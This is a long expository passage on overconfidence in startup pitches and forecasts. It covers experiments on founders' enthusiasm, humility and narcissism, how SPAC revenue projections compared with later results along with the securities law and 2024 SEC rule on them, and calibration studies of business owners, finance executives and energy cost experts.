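An investor might back an enthusiastic founder because she overestimates his chances, or because she would enjoy working with him. To separate these explanations, Hu and Ma ran an experiment with 102 students who had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance at Yale. Each student watched ten pitches drawn at random from a set of 62. After each pitch, the students decided whether to invest and estimated the probability that the company would still be in business three years later if it got funding. They earned course points for choosing companies that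 did well and for accurate estimates.

The experiment is the only part of Hu and Ma's study that uses probabilities, and these come from the student listeners, not the founders. On average, the students gave a company a 31% chance of survival. When a pitch was one standard deviation more positive, their estimate rose by 2.3 points, but there was no reliable effect on how sure they were of it. Among the companies in the experiment that had received funding, the same increase in positivity was associated with a 9.9-point lower chance of survival. Hu and Ma add the two figures to put the students' error at 12.2 points.

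Each extra point of estimated survival raised a student's chance of investing by about 1.9 points. Positivity also raised it by 6.1 points among students with the same estimate, which Hu and Ma treat as a matter of taste. They add the two effects:

$$\underbrace{1.907 \times (0.023 + 0.099)}_{\text{mistaken beliefs: } 0.233} \;+\; \underbrace{0.061}_{\text{taste}} \;=\; 0.294$$

Mistaken beliefs make up about 80% of the total. An earlier version of the paper gave 82%.

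The 80% share for "mistaken beliefs" compares the students with a perfectly informed investor, so it doesn't mean that enthusiasm worked mostly by changing their beliefs. Positivity raised the students' estimates by only 2.3 points, which would raise their chance of investing by about 4.4 points. Taste added 6.1 points, so the change in beliefs made up only about 42% of the two combined. The rest of the "mistaken beliefs" share is investment that the students would have held back if they had known that the more positive companies did worse. In the earlier version, positivity raised the chance of investing by 12.5 points, and by 6.7 points once Hu and Ma held the students' beliefs constant, so beliefs again accounted for a little under half of the effect.

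The 9.9-point drop in survival is also uncertain, because the experiment used only 62 videos and the figure covers only the funded startups among them. Investors may have set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders, which alone could explain the drop. Still, the students were wrong to treat enthusiasm as a good sign for these companies.

### Humility on television

A founder can sound excited and still be modest. In *The power of expressed humility*, Vilanova and Vitanova (2026) had trained coders rate the humility of 140 founders who pitched on the French version of *Shark Tank*, a television show where founders ask investors for money in exchange for shares. They define humility as being willing to see oneself accurately, appreciate what others contribute and stay open to learning. The first of these is close to good calibration, but a founder can give her team generous credit and still be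 far too sure of her launch date.

Vilanova and Vitanova found that a one-unit increase in humility was associated with a nearly 39-point higher chance of an offer, after adjusting for passion, preparedness and charisma, among other traits. This effect is much larger than Hu and Ma's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Its practical importance depends on how much founders differ on the coders' humility scale. The coders may also have rated founders they liked as more humble, and the investors may have liked the same founders for other reasons.

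In Vilanova and Vitanova's second study, 66 French venture capitalists watched two founders answer questions after a pitch. The founders offered comparable investments, but one behaved humbly and the other did not. On a five-point scale, the investors rated the humble founder 1.28 points higher on warmth and trust and 1.71 points higher on the ability to build a team, but 1.11 points lower on the ability to make fast and risky decisions. Investors who were humble themselves responded most warmly to humility.

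This loss of perceived decisiveness may partly explain why founders hide their doubts. A founder who admits that a supplier might let him down could seem more trustworthy but less able to act. Overall, humility seems to have helped the founders on the show, though investors choosing someone to lead a company through a crisis might weigh trustworthiness and decisiveness differently. The experiment used simulated question sessions, so the evidence on actual offers comes only from the television show.

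### Charm and hostility

Although humble founders did well on French television, self-important founders don't always do badly in America. In *Courting the Sharks*, Petrenko, Blake and colleagues (2025) studied two kinds of narcissism on the American *Shark Tank*. Narcissistic admiration is wanting other people to like you and think highly of you, while narcissistic rivalry is putting others down to feel better about yourself.

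*What I learned from analyzing 789 'Shark Tank' pitches*, written by one of the researchers, describes how professional psychologists scored the founders' behaviour on an established scale and how the team measured how positively investors responded. Founders who showed more admiration improved the investors' mood and were more likely to get funding. The reverse was true of founders who showed more rivalry. A University of Oklahoma summary describes admiration as charm, confidence and persuasive storytelling, and rivalry as defensiveness, aggression and a tendency to dominate the conversation.

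These results separate two behaviours that people often call confidence. Investors reward founders who tell a grand story about their company and penalize those who snap at a question about their costs, though both may be equally sure of success. The psychologists scored behaviour, so the scores don't measure how sure a founder was or whether she was right.

Television also affects who pitches and what counts as funding. *Cognitive decision bias among entrepreneurs and investors in televised startup pitch competitions* (Boerner, 2025) describes the German version, in which producers choose the founders and the investors know nothing about them beforehand. The founders pitch for two to five minutes and then answer questions. An on-air deal is only a declaration of intent. The investor's team then checks the company's market and finances, and some deals fall through at that stage.

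If the other shows work in the same way, a founder who gets an offer on air may never receive the money. Investors who know they can still back out may also be more willing to follow a first impression. Producers probably reject many dull founders, so viewers see fewer of them than investors do elsewhere. The investors also have an audience, which may make them quicker to punish rudeness. These conditions may exaggerate the effect of personality. Hu and Ma's accelerators, by contrast, decided in private and committed real money.

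### Whether there is a best level of confidence

If confidence attracts money up to a point and then puts people off, founders have a reason to limit their exaggeration. In *Confidence is good; too much, not so much*, Chan, Moy and colleagues (2021) looked for such a point in over 70,000 projects on Kickstarter, where people pay in advance towards new products. They measured both how confident founders were and how confident they appeared, and found that a middle level was best for the amount raised, the project's popularity and its chance of success.

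Chan and colleagues argue that they can infer cause and effect because they measured confidence before anyone knew how the campaign would end. This rules out success as the cause of the founders' confidence, but it doesn't rule out a third factor, such as a finished prototype that makes its inventor confident and also attracts backers. The best level of confidence in the study is the best for raising money, which isn't necessarily the level that the project's prospects justify.

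Enthusiasm may also have a best level. ScienceDaily's *Finding the ‘Goldilocks’ level of enthusiasm for business pitches* (2019) reports that how long a founder stays at the highest level of excitement helps to predict funding. Hu and Ma's main result is not evidence for or against a best level, because they fitted a straight line, which can't show a peak. The most positive fifth of their pitches did much better than the least positive fifth, but a few extremely excited founders could still have put investors off.

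Brahmana and Kontesa found no such limit in *‘No Better Fund Without Me!’*. Indonesian startup founders who scored higher on a standard narcissism questionnaire were more likely to get funding. The questionnaire may have combined the charm that helped founders on *Shark Tank* with the hostility that hurt them. Investors may also have different tastes, and narcissistic founders may simply ask more investors for money. Comparing only who got funded can't separate these explanations.

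### How the findings fit together

In most of these studies, investors responded to a founder's manner as well as to the business, and they liked founders who seemed warm. Warm words and a pleasant voice were associated with funding in the accelerator videos, as were humility on French television and charm on American television. Founders' claims about their own ability and attacks on other people were associated with less funding.

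The results for humility and narcissistic admiration may be compatible, even though a humble founder accepts her limits and an admiration-seeking one wants to look impressive. Vilanova and Vitanova adjusted for passion and charisma, so their result compares founders who were similar in both. A founder could tell an exciting story about her product and also say which parts she hasn't solved. French and American investors may also respond differently, and the two teams of raters may have scored similar behaviour under different names.

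The humility result also seems to conflict with the laboratory finding that people give lower ratings to advisers who say they are "not sure". The difference may arise because a laboratory participant wants one correct answer, while an investor is choosing someone to work with for years and may value a founder who will listen to advice.

Only Hu and Ma's results cover what later happened to the companies. The other studies show which founders attract money, but not whether the investors chose well. Humble founders may make better forecasts because they see themselves more accurately, but investors' offers on television don't show whether this is true.

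The evidence gives founders little reason to claim near-certainty. An excited founder who gives an honest 60% chance of success might benefit as much from her voice as one who claims 95%, and the studies of videos and television pitches did not test whether the higher number adds anything. *The Art of Startup Pitches* (Nyilasy, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 5,300 ventures, classes passion and concrete language as costless signals, and money already raised, intellectual property and the team's credentials as costly ones. It concludes that founders should combine the two.

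## Company projections compared with later results, and the law on them

The studies of real pitches measured founders' voices, words and manner, but not their predictions. Anyone can check the published predictions of hundreds of young American companies that went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, a listed shell that raises money first and then looks for a private business to merge with. Most of these companies forecast their revenue several years ahead. Once listed, they had to publish their accounts, so researchers could compare the forecasts with actual revenue.

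### How a SPAC merger works

In *Special Purpose Acquisition Companies, Shell Companies, and Projections* (2024), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the share market regulator, describes how these shell companies merge with private ones. A sponsor sets up the shell and sells its shares to the public, often at $10 each, with rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. The money goes into a trust, and the sponsor usually has about two years to find a private company. When it proposes a merger, each shareholder can take back about $10 a share from the trust or keep the shares and own part of the combined company. If the sponsor finds no company in time, the shareholders get their money back.

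The sponsor has a strong reason to complete a merger, even a poor one. It typically gets around 20% of the SPAC's shares at a steep discount, and these are generally worthless unless a merger goes through. Suppose the public buys 20 million shares at $10 and the sponsor holds another 5 million that cost it almost nothing. If the merged company's shares fall to $4, investors who stayed in lose 60% of their money, but the sponsor still has shares worth $20 million. Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, cite research by Gahng, Ritter and Zhang that puts the sponsor's average gain at $51 million.

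A bold forecast helps the sponsor win the shareholders' vote and persuade them to leave their money in the trust. It also helps the private company's owners justify a higher price.

SPACs were fairly rare until 2020. The SEC counted 59 SPAC initial public offerings (IPOs) in 2019 and 613 in 2021, when they made up 63% of all IPOs. The number fell to 31 in 2023.

### The safe harbour

Companies that go public through an ordinary IPO in the United States rarely publish forecasts, because investors who lose money can sue over them. Companies already on the stock market have more protection under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, including revenue projections and plans for future products. A company can use this defence if it labelled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong,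 or if the investors suing it can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Dambra and colleagues read the Act as not protecting deliberate lies, though some courts have let good warnings protect a company regardless of what the speaker knew. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, not to cases brought by the SEC or prosecutors.

According to *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?*, Dambra, Even-Tov and George's summary of an earlier version of the same study, Congress left IPOs out because it doubted the information that private firms provide. It also left out "blank check companies", shells that raise money to buy a business they haven't yet chosen. SPACs seem to fit that description, but the SEC's definition covered only shells that sold penny stock (very cheap shares). SPACs fell outside it because they raised more than $5 million.

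A SPAC is already listed when it merges, so lawyers argued that its forecasts about the company it is merging with had the same protection as any other listed company's forecasts, but this was never certain. In April 2021 John Coates, then acting head of the SEC's corporate finance division, said that a SPAC merger might count as an IPO under the Act, which would put its forecasts outside the safe harbour.

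### How the forecasts turned out

In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022), Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues examined SPAC mergers over nearly two decades. In 80% of them, the company published at least one financial projection, and the average projection reached almost four years ahead. This is unusual because companies with uncertain prospects normally publish fewer forecasts than others, and even established listed companies rarely forecast more than one or two years ahead publicly.

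*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* found that companies that merged with SPACs met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check, and did worse on forecasts for more distant years. Its abstract gives 35% as the share of firms that met their projections, which is a slightly different measure. Companies whose sponsors had run only one SPAC missed by more than those with repeat sponsors.

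How bad 35% is depends on what the forecasts meant, since the companies gave a single figure without a probability. If a forecast of $50 million in revenue meant that the company was nearly certain to reach it, companies should have met about 95% of such forecasts. If the figure was the middle of the range that the company expected, they should have met half. An honest company could miss most of the time if it published its average expected revenue. For example, a company with a one in four chance of $100 million in revenue and a three in four chance of $20 million has an average expected revenue of $40 million, and it would fall short of that figure three times out of four.

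Blankespoor and colleagues also compared the growth that SPAC companies projected with the growth that other companies achieved, which largely avoids this problem because it compares averages. SPAC companies projected average revenue growth of 116% a year, while recent IPO companies had achieved 41% and a group of similar listed companies 36%.

At the forecast growth rate of 116% a year, revenue of $10 million becomes $21.6 million after one year, $46.7 million after two and about $101 million after three. At 41%, the rate for a typical IPO company, it becomes $14.1 million, $19.9 million and about $28 million. An investor who expects the company to be worth five times its third-year revenue would value it at about $504 million using the forecast and $140 million using the typical rate.

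Average growth rates can mislead, because one company that grows 900%, from $1 million to $10 million, can pull up the average for many others. Blankespoor and colleagues therefore also checked where the projections fell among the actual results of IPO companies. The average one-year projection was at the 86th percentile and the average five-year projection at the 97th, so if SPAC companies grew like IPO companies, only about 14% would reach the one-year projection and 3% the five-year one.

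Only 38% of the companies gave any guidance in the year after the merger, and it looked ahead about seven months on average. As ordinary listed companies, they had a clearer right to the safe harbour than before, but they no longer had to win a vote or persuade shareholders to leave money in a trust. Legal protection may have made the long pre-merger forecasts possible, but it can't be the main reason companies published them.

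Overly optimistic forecasts also occur outside SPACs. Blankespoor and colleagues cite a 2011 review of 22 studies from 11 countries, mostly countries where companies publish forecasts in ordinary IPOs. Most of the studies found that the forecasts were too optimistic.

### Who responded to the boldest forecasts

Dambra and colleagues examined whether investors recognized that the forecasts were optimistic. They collected 373 mergers announced between January 2010 and June 2022 in which the company had forecast revenue for at least two years. The forecasts implied average yearly revenue growth of 68%, with a median of 39%.

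These figures are well below Blankespoor and colleagues' 116%, and the formula probably explains part of the difference. It spreads growth over the number of years forecast, but three yearly figures cover only two years of growth. A company that forecasts $10 million, $20 million and $40 million expects to double every year, but the formula gives it a growth rate of 59%.

The table divides the companies into four equal groups by forecast growth. The last three rows cover only completed mergers, which Dambra and colleagues sorted again.

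| | Slowest quarter | Second | Third | Fastest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth per year | 9% | 26% | 56% | 180% |
| Share price gain around the announcement, relative to the market | 1.4% | 2.8% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Twitter posts mentioning the SPAC | 112 | 218 | 296 | 348 |
| Share return in the year after the merger | −9% | −30% | −53% | −56% |
| Companies that investors sued over false or misleading statements | 9% | 8% | 21% | 28% |
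| Revenue in the year before the merger | $670m | $330m | $161m | $5m |

Small investors responded most to the bold forecasts. In the five days around the announcement, they bought more shares than they sold in every group, but the excess was 12.4% of their trading for the quarter of companies forecasting the fastest growth and 1.6% for the quarter forecasting the slowest. Trades above $50,000, which Dambra and colleagues took to be by institutions such as funds, showed no consistent relation to forecast growth, and neither did newspaper coverage or the number of analysts who followed the company.

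Dambra and colleagues then adjusted for the company's past revenue and growth, its age and the terms of the deal. Their estimates imply that when a company forecast twice the growth rate, its share price rose about 2 percentage points more at the announcement, but its return was about 12 percentage points lower in the year after the merger. On average, investors who bought at the announcement because of the forecast would have lost far more than they gained from the early rise.

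For the first full year after the merger, the median forecast was only about 5% above actual revenue, but the average was more than double actual revenue because a few companies missed by enormous amounts. Among the quarter of companies that forecast the fastest growth, the average forecast was nearly five times actual revenue. Once Dambra and colleagues took past revenue into account, however, the forecast growth rate no longer reliably predicted how far a company would miss, so an investor could have learned much the same from seeing that the company had hardly any sales.

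The lawsuits are evidence against the view that the safe harbour gave companies a "license to lie". Investors sued companies in the fastest quarter three times as often as those in the slowest, even though they had had much less time to do so. The fastest had been public for 13 months on average and the slowest for 36. Many of the cases were unresolved when the data ended in August 2022, so the figures count companies that were sued, whether or not they had broken the law.

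The study's main weakness is that the bold forecasters were a different kind of company. They averaged seven or eight years old and had almost no revenue, while the quarter of companies forecasting the slowest growth averaged about 25 years old and had hundreds of millions in sales. Small investors may simply like shares that resemble lottery tickets, and the companies that issue them also tend to publish steep forecasts. Dambra and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they calculate that a hidden factor would need at least twice the influence of the strongest one they measured to overturn their main results.

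Timing might also matter, because three quarters of the deals came in 2020 and 2021, and share prices fell widely in 2022. But when Dambra and colleagues compared each company with listed firms of similar size in the same industry, the fastest quarter of companies still did worse. They trailed those firms by 61%, compared with 19% for the slowest quarter.

### A study that found no harm

*SPACs and Forward-Looking Disclosure*, by Chapman, Frankel and Martin of Washington University in St. Louis, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers read 236 investor presentations from SPAC mergers announced between 2015 and 2020, of which 220 contained a forecast. Share prices rose when companies published forecasts, and the gains did not later reverse. When companies gave more forecasts, their shares continued to rise and fewer shareholders asked for their money back. Small investors bought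 fewer of these companies' shares and institutions bought more. An excited tone made no difference to any of these outcomes.

The two studies measured different things, so their results could both be right. Chapman and colleagues looked at whether a company gave forecasts, how many kinds it gave and how positive the language was, while Dambra and colleagues looked at how much growth the company promised. A company that forecasts 10% annual growth in revenue, profit, margins and capital spending gives more forecasts than one that forecasts only that its revenue will triple every year, but the second company's claim is bolder. Investors could reasonably reward the first company for its detail and still lose money on the second.

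This would also fit the finding about tone, since a company can describe a plan to triple its revenue every year in neutral language, or use positive adjectives without committing to a number.

A comparison between companies with and without forecasts also rests on little data, because only 16 of the 236 presentations contained no forecasts. Those 16 may differ from the rest in other ways. Dambra and colleagues left out biotechnology companies, for example, because most of them give no financial projections and their investors look at drugs in development instead.

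Of Dambra and colleagues' 373 deals, 228 came after Chapman and colleagues' sample ended. The different years can't fully explain the difference in the studies' results, because the earlier version of Dambra and colleagues' study, which used 142 deals from 2010 to 2020, also found that small investors were drawn to the steepest forecasts and that shares in the companies that made them did worst over the following six, twelve and 24 months.

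The date from which returns are measured could also matter. Dambra and colleagues measured them from the completion of the merger. Before that, shareholders can still redeem their shares for about $10, so the price is unlikely to fall much below that. A study that measures returns from the announcement includes several months of this price floor, so it would tend to find fewer reversals.

Dambra and colleagues have the better evidence on whether steep growth forecasts are a warning sign, because they measured how steep the forecasts were and followed the companies past the merger. Chapman and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat every forecast as hype. Both studies report correlations, so neither shows what investors would have done if the same companies had published no forecasts.

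### The 2024 rule

The SEC (2024) adopted new rules for SPACs in January 2024, effective 1 July. The rules remove the safe harbour by widening the definition of a blank check company. The term now includes SPACs and other shells that fell outside the old definition only because they did not sell penny stock (Cooley PubCo, 2024).

The private company now shares legal responsibility for the registration statement, the document a SPAC files with the SEC when the merger involves issuing new shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement in that document without proving intent to deceive. Companies must also disclose the material assumptions behind any projection.

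The SEC still allows companies to publish five-year projections. If investors sue, a company can point to its warnings under a doctrine that judges developed before the 1995 Act. But it faces a higher expected cost if the forecast fails, which may deter misleading forecasts but, as in the earlier cheap-talk example, may also discourage companies worth funding from publishing forecasts.

### A simulation of the rule

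In *Learning from the Market*, a study summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yuchi Yao of the University of Oregon used a language model trained on financial text to sort the sentences in 709 conference calls about SPAC mergers. About 12% of the sentences were forward-looking, and most of those gave specifics such as timelines, capacity plans and targets. Polestar, an electric-car maker, gave target launch years for three future models in its 2021 merger, and the dates for two of them proved too optimistic.

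Yao then built a mathematical model of how companies choose when and how to go public, using American data from 2010 to mid-2023. In the model, projections help sophisticated investors screen companies, but less sophisticated investors take them too literally. When sophisticated investors are unsure about a weak company, money from the others can still be enough to complete the merger. Yao ran the model again with companies that go public through SPACs facing the same liability for forecasts as those that go public through IPOs.

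Among 6,592 large private firms, the rule change stopped 115 weak mergers. Less sophisticated investors would have lost about $50 million on each, or $5.75 billion in total. But the change also made the option of a SPAC merger less valuable to many other firms, some of which had to wait longer to raise money from public investors or never raised it. Yao estimates this loss at $9.80 billion, so the change costs about $4.05 billion more than it saves.

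The larger figure doesn't quite match Yao's average loss of $1.64 million per firm, which comes to about $10.8 billion over 6,592 firms. Using that total would raise the net cost to about $5.1 billion, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

The simulation shows what follows if its model describes investors and companies correctly. It does not show what happened after the rule took effect in July 2024, because Yao's data end before then. The model can account for companies that respond to the rule by switching routes, waiting or staying private, whereas a simple comparison of SPAC mergers before and after 2024 would confuse those responses with the rule's effect on forecasts. But the model's results depend on quantities nobody can observe directly, such as how literally small investors take a projection. The benefits would equal the costs if the rule stopped 196 weak mergers instead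 of 115, or if small investors lost about $85 million on each.

Subtracting one total from the other also involves a judgment about fairness. The $5.75 billion comes from people who misunderstood a forecast, and the $9.80 billion from the owners of private companies. Those owners may value a SPAC merger partly because it lets them sell shares to buyers who expect too much, and a regulator might not want to count losing that chance as a loss. However, the $5.75 billion leaves out what small investors gain on stronger deals.

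Yao suggests keeping projections, rather than returning to the old rules, but requiring clearer assumptions, downside scenarios and a standard way of presenting uncertainty. The SEC's rules already require companies to disclose their assumptions. A standard presentation of uncertainty would go further, because if companies gave ranges with probabilities attached, readers could later check whether the projections were overprecise as well as optimistic.

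### What has happened since

Companies still use SPACs. In *Analysis-Defense, space firms turn to SPACs as investor appetite soars*, the Reuters journalists Srivastava and Kalita (2026) count six SPAC mergers with defence and space companies by mid-September 2026, about 10% of all SPAC deals announced that year. One was a $2.3 billion deal for Ursa Major, which makes propulsion systems for rockets and missiles. An analyst at Renaissance Capital, a research firm, told them that SPAC investors don't necessarily need to see revenue before buying into a promising startup. Investors who buy without seeing revenue have to rely on claims about the future, whether or not a legal safe harbour covers those claims.

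The SEC has since moved towards lighter regulation of companies going public. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (2026) describes 2026 proposals that would let companies that merged with a SPAC within the past three years use a shorter form to sell more shares. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May that he would welcome changes to the "gun-jumping" rules, which limit what a company may say while it is going public. Looser limits could bring more forecasts into ordinary IPOs. Neither step would in itself restore the safe harbour for SPAC companies.

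Private lawsuits may be a weaker penalty than one would expect from their number. Law360's *SPAC Settlements Drove Down Chancery Deal Values In 2025* reports that the end of a wave of SPAC cases caused a surge of settlements in the Delaware Chancery Court, where investors bring many disputes against company directors. But investors who settled received less money than at any time in the previous five years.

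It will take years to learn whether the 2024 rule improved the forecasts. A company that merged in late 2024 and projected its revenue four years ahead won't have results for all four years until 2029.

### Where a failed forecast becomes a false statement

US law does not punish a company merely because its forecast fails. Investors and prosecutors have to show that a statement was false or misleading when the company made it. This is easier for some kinds of statements than for others.

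| Statement | Kind | When it can lead to liability |
|---|---|---|
| "Our prototype drives under its own power." | Present fact | If it doesn't |
| "We will deliver 1,000 trucks by 2028." | Forecast | If the speaker didn't believe it or hid facts that undermined it |
| "We believe our brakes meet the federal standard." | Opinion | If the speaker didn't believe it, or left out facts that made its basis misleading |
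| "Our trucks will change the world." | Vague praise | Almost never |

Courts call vague praise "puffery" and assume that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The law is therefore most lenient toward the claims that are hardest to check. A founder who wants to sound certain is legally safer calling a product "revolutionary" than giving a date and a number, although the date and number would be more useful to an investor.

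The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes. When it sold shares, it wrote that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug companies, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11.

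The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still win by showing that the speaker did not hold the opinion, or that the sentence contained a false fact, as in "we believe our screens are the sharpest because we own a patent" when there is no patent. They can also win by showing that the company left out facts about how it formed the opinion, and that the omission would mislead a reasonable investor. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

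For forecasts, the ruling mostly covers the strategic part of overconfidence, the gap between what a founder says and what he privately believes. If he tells investors he believes the truck has a 90% chance of shipping by June, but puts it at 20% in his emails, he has misstated his own belief. If he sincerely believes 90% and is a poor judge, the law does little. The exception is a founder who implies a basis he lacks, for example by quoting 90% when no engineer has estimated the remaining work, or when his engineers have told him June is impossible.

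A company's warning is also misleading if it says that supply problems "could" occur when they have already begun. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in a case against the toy maker Funko that certain warnings about problems that "could" occur were not forward-looking statements, so the safe harbour did not cover them, as Debevoise (2026) reports.

The best-known SPAC prosecution concerned claims about present facts rather than projections. Nikola, which was developing electric and hydrogen trucks, went public through a SPAC in June 2020. Its founder, Trevor Milton, had told the public that an early prototype worked, although the company had filmed it rolling down a slope without power. He had also claimed that Nikola was already producing cheap hydrogen when it was producing none. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of one count of securities fraud and two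 of wire fraud, and acquitted him of another securities fraud charge. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023. President Donald Trump pardoned him in March 2025, while he was free during his appeal. Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million to settle the SEC's charges, and it filed for bankruptcy in February 2025.

If Milton had only predicted that Nikola would have a working truck and cheap hydrogen within five years, prosecutors would have had to prove that he didn't believe it. Prosecutors could check his actual claims about the prototype against the truck itself. False claims about the present also make a forecast more believable, since an investor who believes the truck already drives will think deliveries in two years much more likely.

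Presto Automation, which went public through a SPAC in 2022, sold an AI voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto had also not disclosed that its early installations used another firm's speech recognition. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the law again but did not fine it, partly because of its poor finances. A forecast that the system would one day take most orders unaided would have been much harder to challenge, even though an investor in 2022 could have lost just as much by believing it.

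## Surveys and tournaments that ask for probabilities

SPAC companies published one revenue projection per year without a probability, so we can tell how often they fell short but not how sure they were. Several surveys and forecasting tournaments have asked people directly for a probability or a range. Most respondents were filling in a questionnaire and had no investor to impress, so their errors should mainly reflect sincere overconfidence.

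### New owners' odds of success

The oldest and least exact of these surveys is reported in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988). In spring 1985, the researchers asked American business owners for the odds of their business succeeding, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and then for the odds of "any business like yours". Hogarth and Karelaia cite the answers of 2,994 owners.

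On average, the owners gave their own businesses 8.1 chances in 10 of succeeding and similar businesses 5.9. Earlier studies reviewed by Cooper and colleagues suggested that 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, so at best about half would still have the same owner. Of the 31-point gap between 81% and 50%, about 22 points come from the owners' belief that they would do better than similar businesses, and the other 9 from overrating similar businesses. An owner who learned the base rate but still thought he was an exception would correct only the smaller error.

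Cooper and colleagues also found that nine factors earlier studies had linked to success, including education, number of partners and starting capital, together explained only 1% of the variation in the owners' stated odds. Owners who had been in business for 16 months or more were as optimistic as those who had just started. If half the businesses succeeded and the odds were unrelated to which ones did, the owners' average Brier score would be about 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by all saying 50%.

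But nobody can calculate the owners' real score, because the questionnaire didn't define success. The survival studies count a shop as discontinued even if its owner sold it at a profit. The owners had also been in business for a median of 12 months, so the fastest failures had already dropped out and the remaining businesses had better odds than new ones. Nearly half were retailers, and Cooper and colleagues note that high-technology firms seem to survive much more often. The 1988 paper compares the owners' odds with the outcomes of other people's businesses, because the researchers had only begun to follow the businesses in the survey.

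Sixty-eight percent of the owners thought their odds were better than those of similar businesses, and 5% thought they were worse. The sample was broad, so the owners as a group can't have been that far above average. This result doesn't depend on survival rates.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Forecasts of stock returns are much easier to score than forecasts of business success. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), used a quarterly survey of American financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive gave a best guess for the return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The two figures form an 80%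 range.

Executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the market's return. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell inside the range 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, the share was only 59%. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, for example from −2% to 12.5%. The middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that.

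The executives weren't too optimistic on average, however. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the data to 2018 and linked 14,800 forecasts to the individuals who made them. The average forecast return and the average actual return were both 5.0%, but actual returns fell within the executives' ranges only 31.5% of the time. This is the clearest example of overprecision without optimism in the research on business people, and checking only the averages would not have revealed it.

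Many executives answered the survey year after year, so Boutros and colleagues could see whether they learned from their misses. Executives whose range had missed the outcome widened their next one by about 2 points, from an average of 12.3 points. At that rate, they would need about 14 misses to reach the historical width of roughly 40 points. In practice they would never reach it, because the effect shrank with each miss, from 3 points after the first to zero after the ninth. Executives whose range had contained the outcome narrowed their next one by 5.6 points on average. Some of this movement may be chance, since someone who gives an unusually narrow range one year is likely both to miss and to give a wider range the next.

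The worst-calibrated executives learned the least from their misses. Boutros and colleagues sorted the executives by how well calibrated their first four forecasts were. After a miss, the worst quarter widened their ranges by 3.2% and the best quarter by 23.7%. They explain this with a model in which a person who is very sure that the market is calm treats a crash as a fluke. The same would apply to a founder who is certain of his schedule and blames each delay on a one-off problem with a supplier.

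Ben-David and colleagues also asked executives for ranges on the returns of their own firms' projects, which a finance chief might be able to predict much better than stock returns. These ranges were also very narrow compared with how much the firms' actual returns varied. Executives who were overprecise about the market tended to be overprecise about their projects, and their firms invested more and borrowed more. Ben-David and colleagues don't claim that the overprecision caused the spending.

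Only 5% to 8% of the executives replied to each survey, so those who did may be unusual, though it isn't obvious why overprecise people would be more likely to reply. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki that found similar miscalibration among Japanese chief executives over 50 years of surveys.

### Energy costs, experts and trend lines

Engineers and scientists who forecast the cost of a technology know far more about it than a finance chief knows about next year's stock market. Energy researchers have often asked such experts for ranges of future costs, a method called expert elicitation. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks experts' ranges for 2019 costs against the actual costs and against forecasts from simple formulas.

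The formulas extend past trends. One group uses Moore's law in a general form, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other uses Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936:

$$C(x) = C_1\,x^{-b}$$

*C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the total number of units produced so far, and *b* measures how fast producers learn. If *b* is 0.32, cost falls by about 20% each time total production doubles. A device that cost $100 after a thousand units would cost $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand.

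Neither formula uses any information about physics, factories or government policy. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on past data for 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

A forecaster can get a range as well as a best guess by treating yearly cost changes as partly random. Suppose a solar panel costs $1.00, its cost falls by 10% in a typical year, and random shocks move it by about 15% a year in either direction. The central forecast after ten years is 35 cents, but the shocks accumulate, so the 80% range runs from about 19 to 64 cents. People who forecast by instinct rarely give a range whose top is more than three times its bottom. In Oxford Martin School's *Can we predict what will happen to the cost of technology*, Doyne Farmer describes testing a method of this kind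 by forecasting from various points in the past as if he didn't know what happened next.

Meng and colleagues could compare the experts and the formulas on six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists these as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water. The formulas' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' central forecasts were closer to that cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the formulas', which suggests that the experts were overprecise, as the finance chiefs were.

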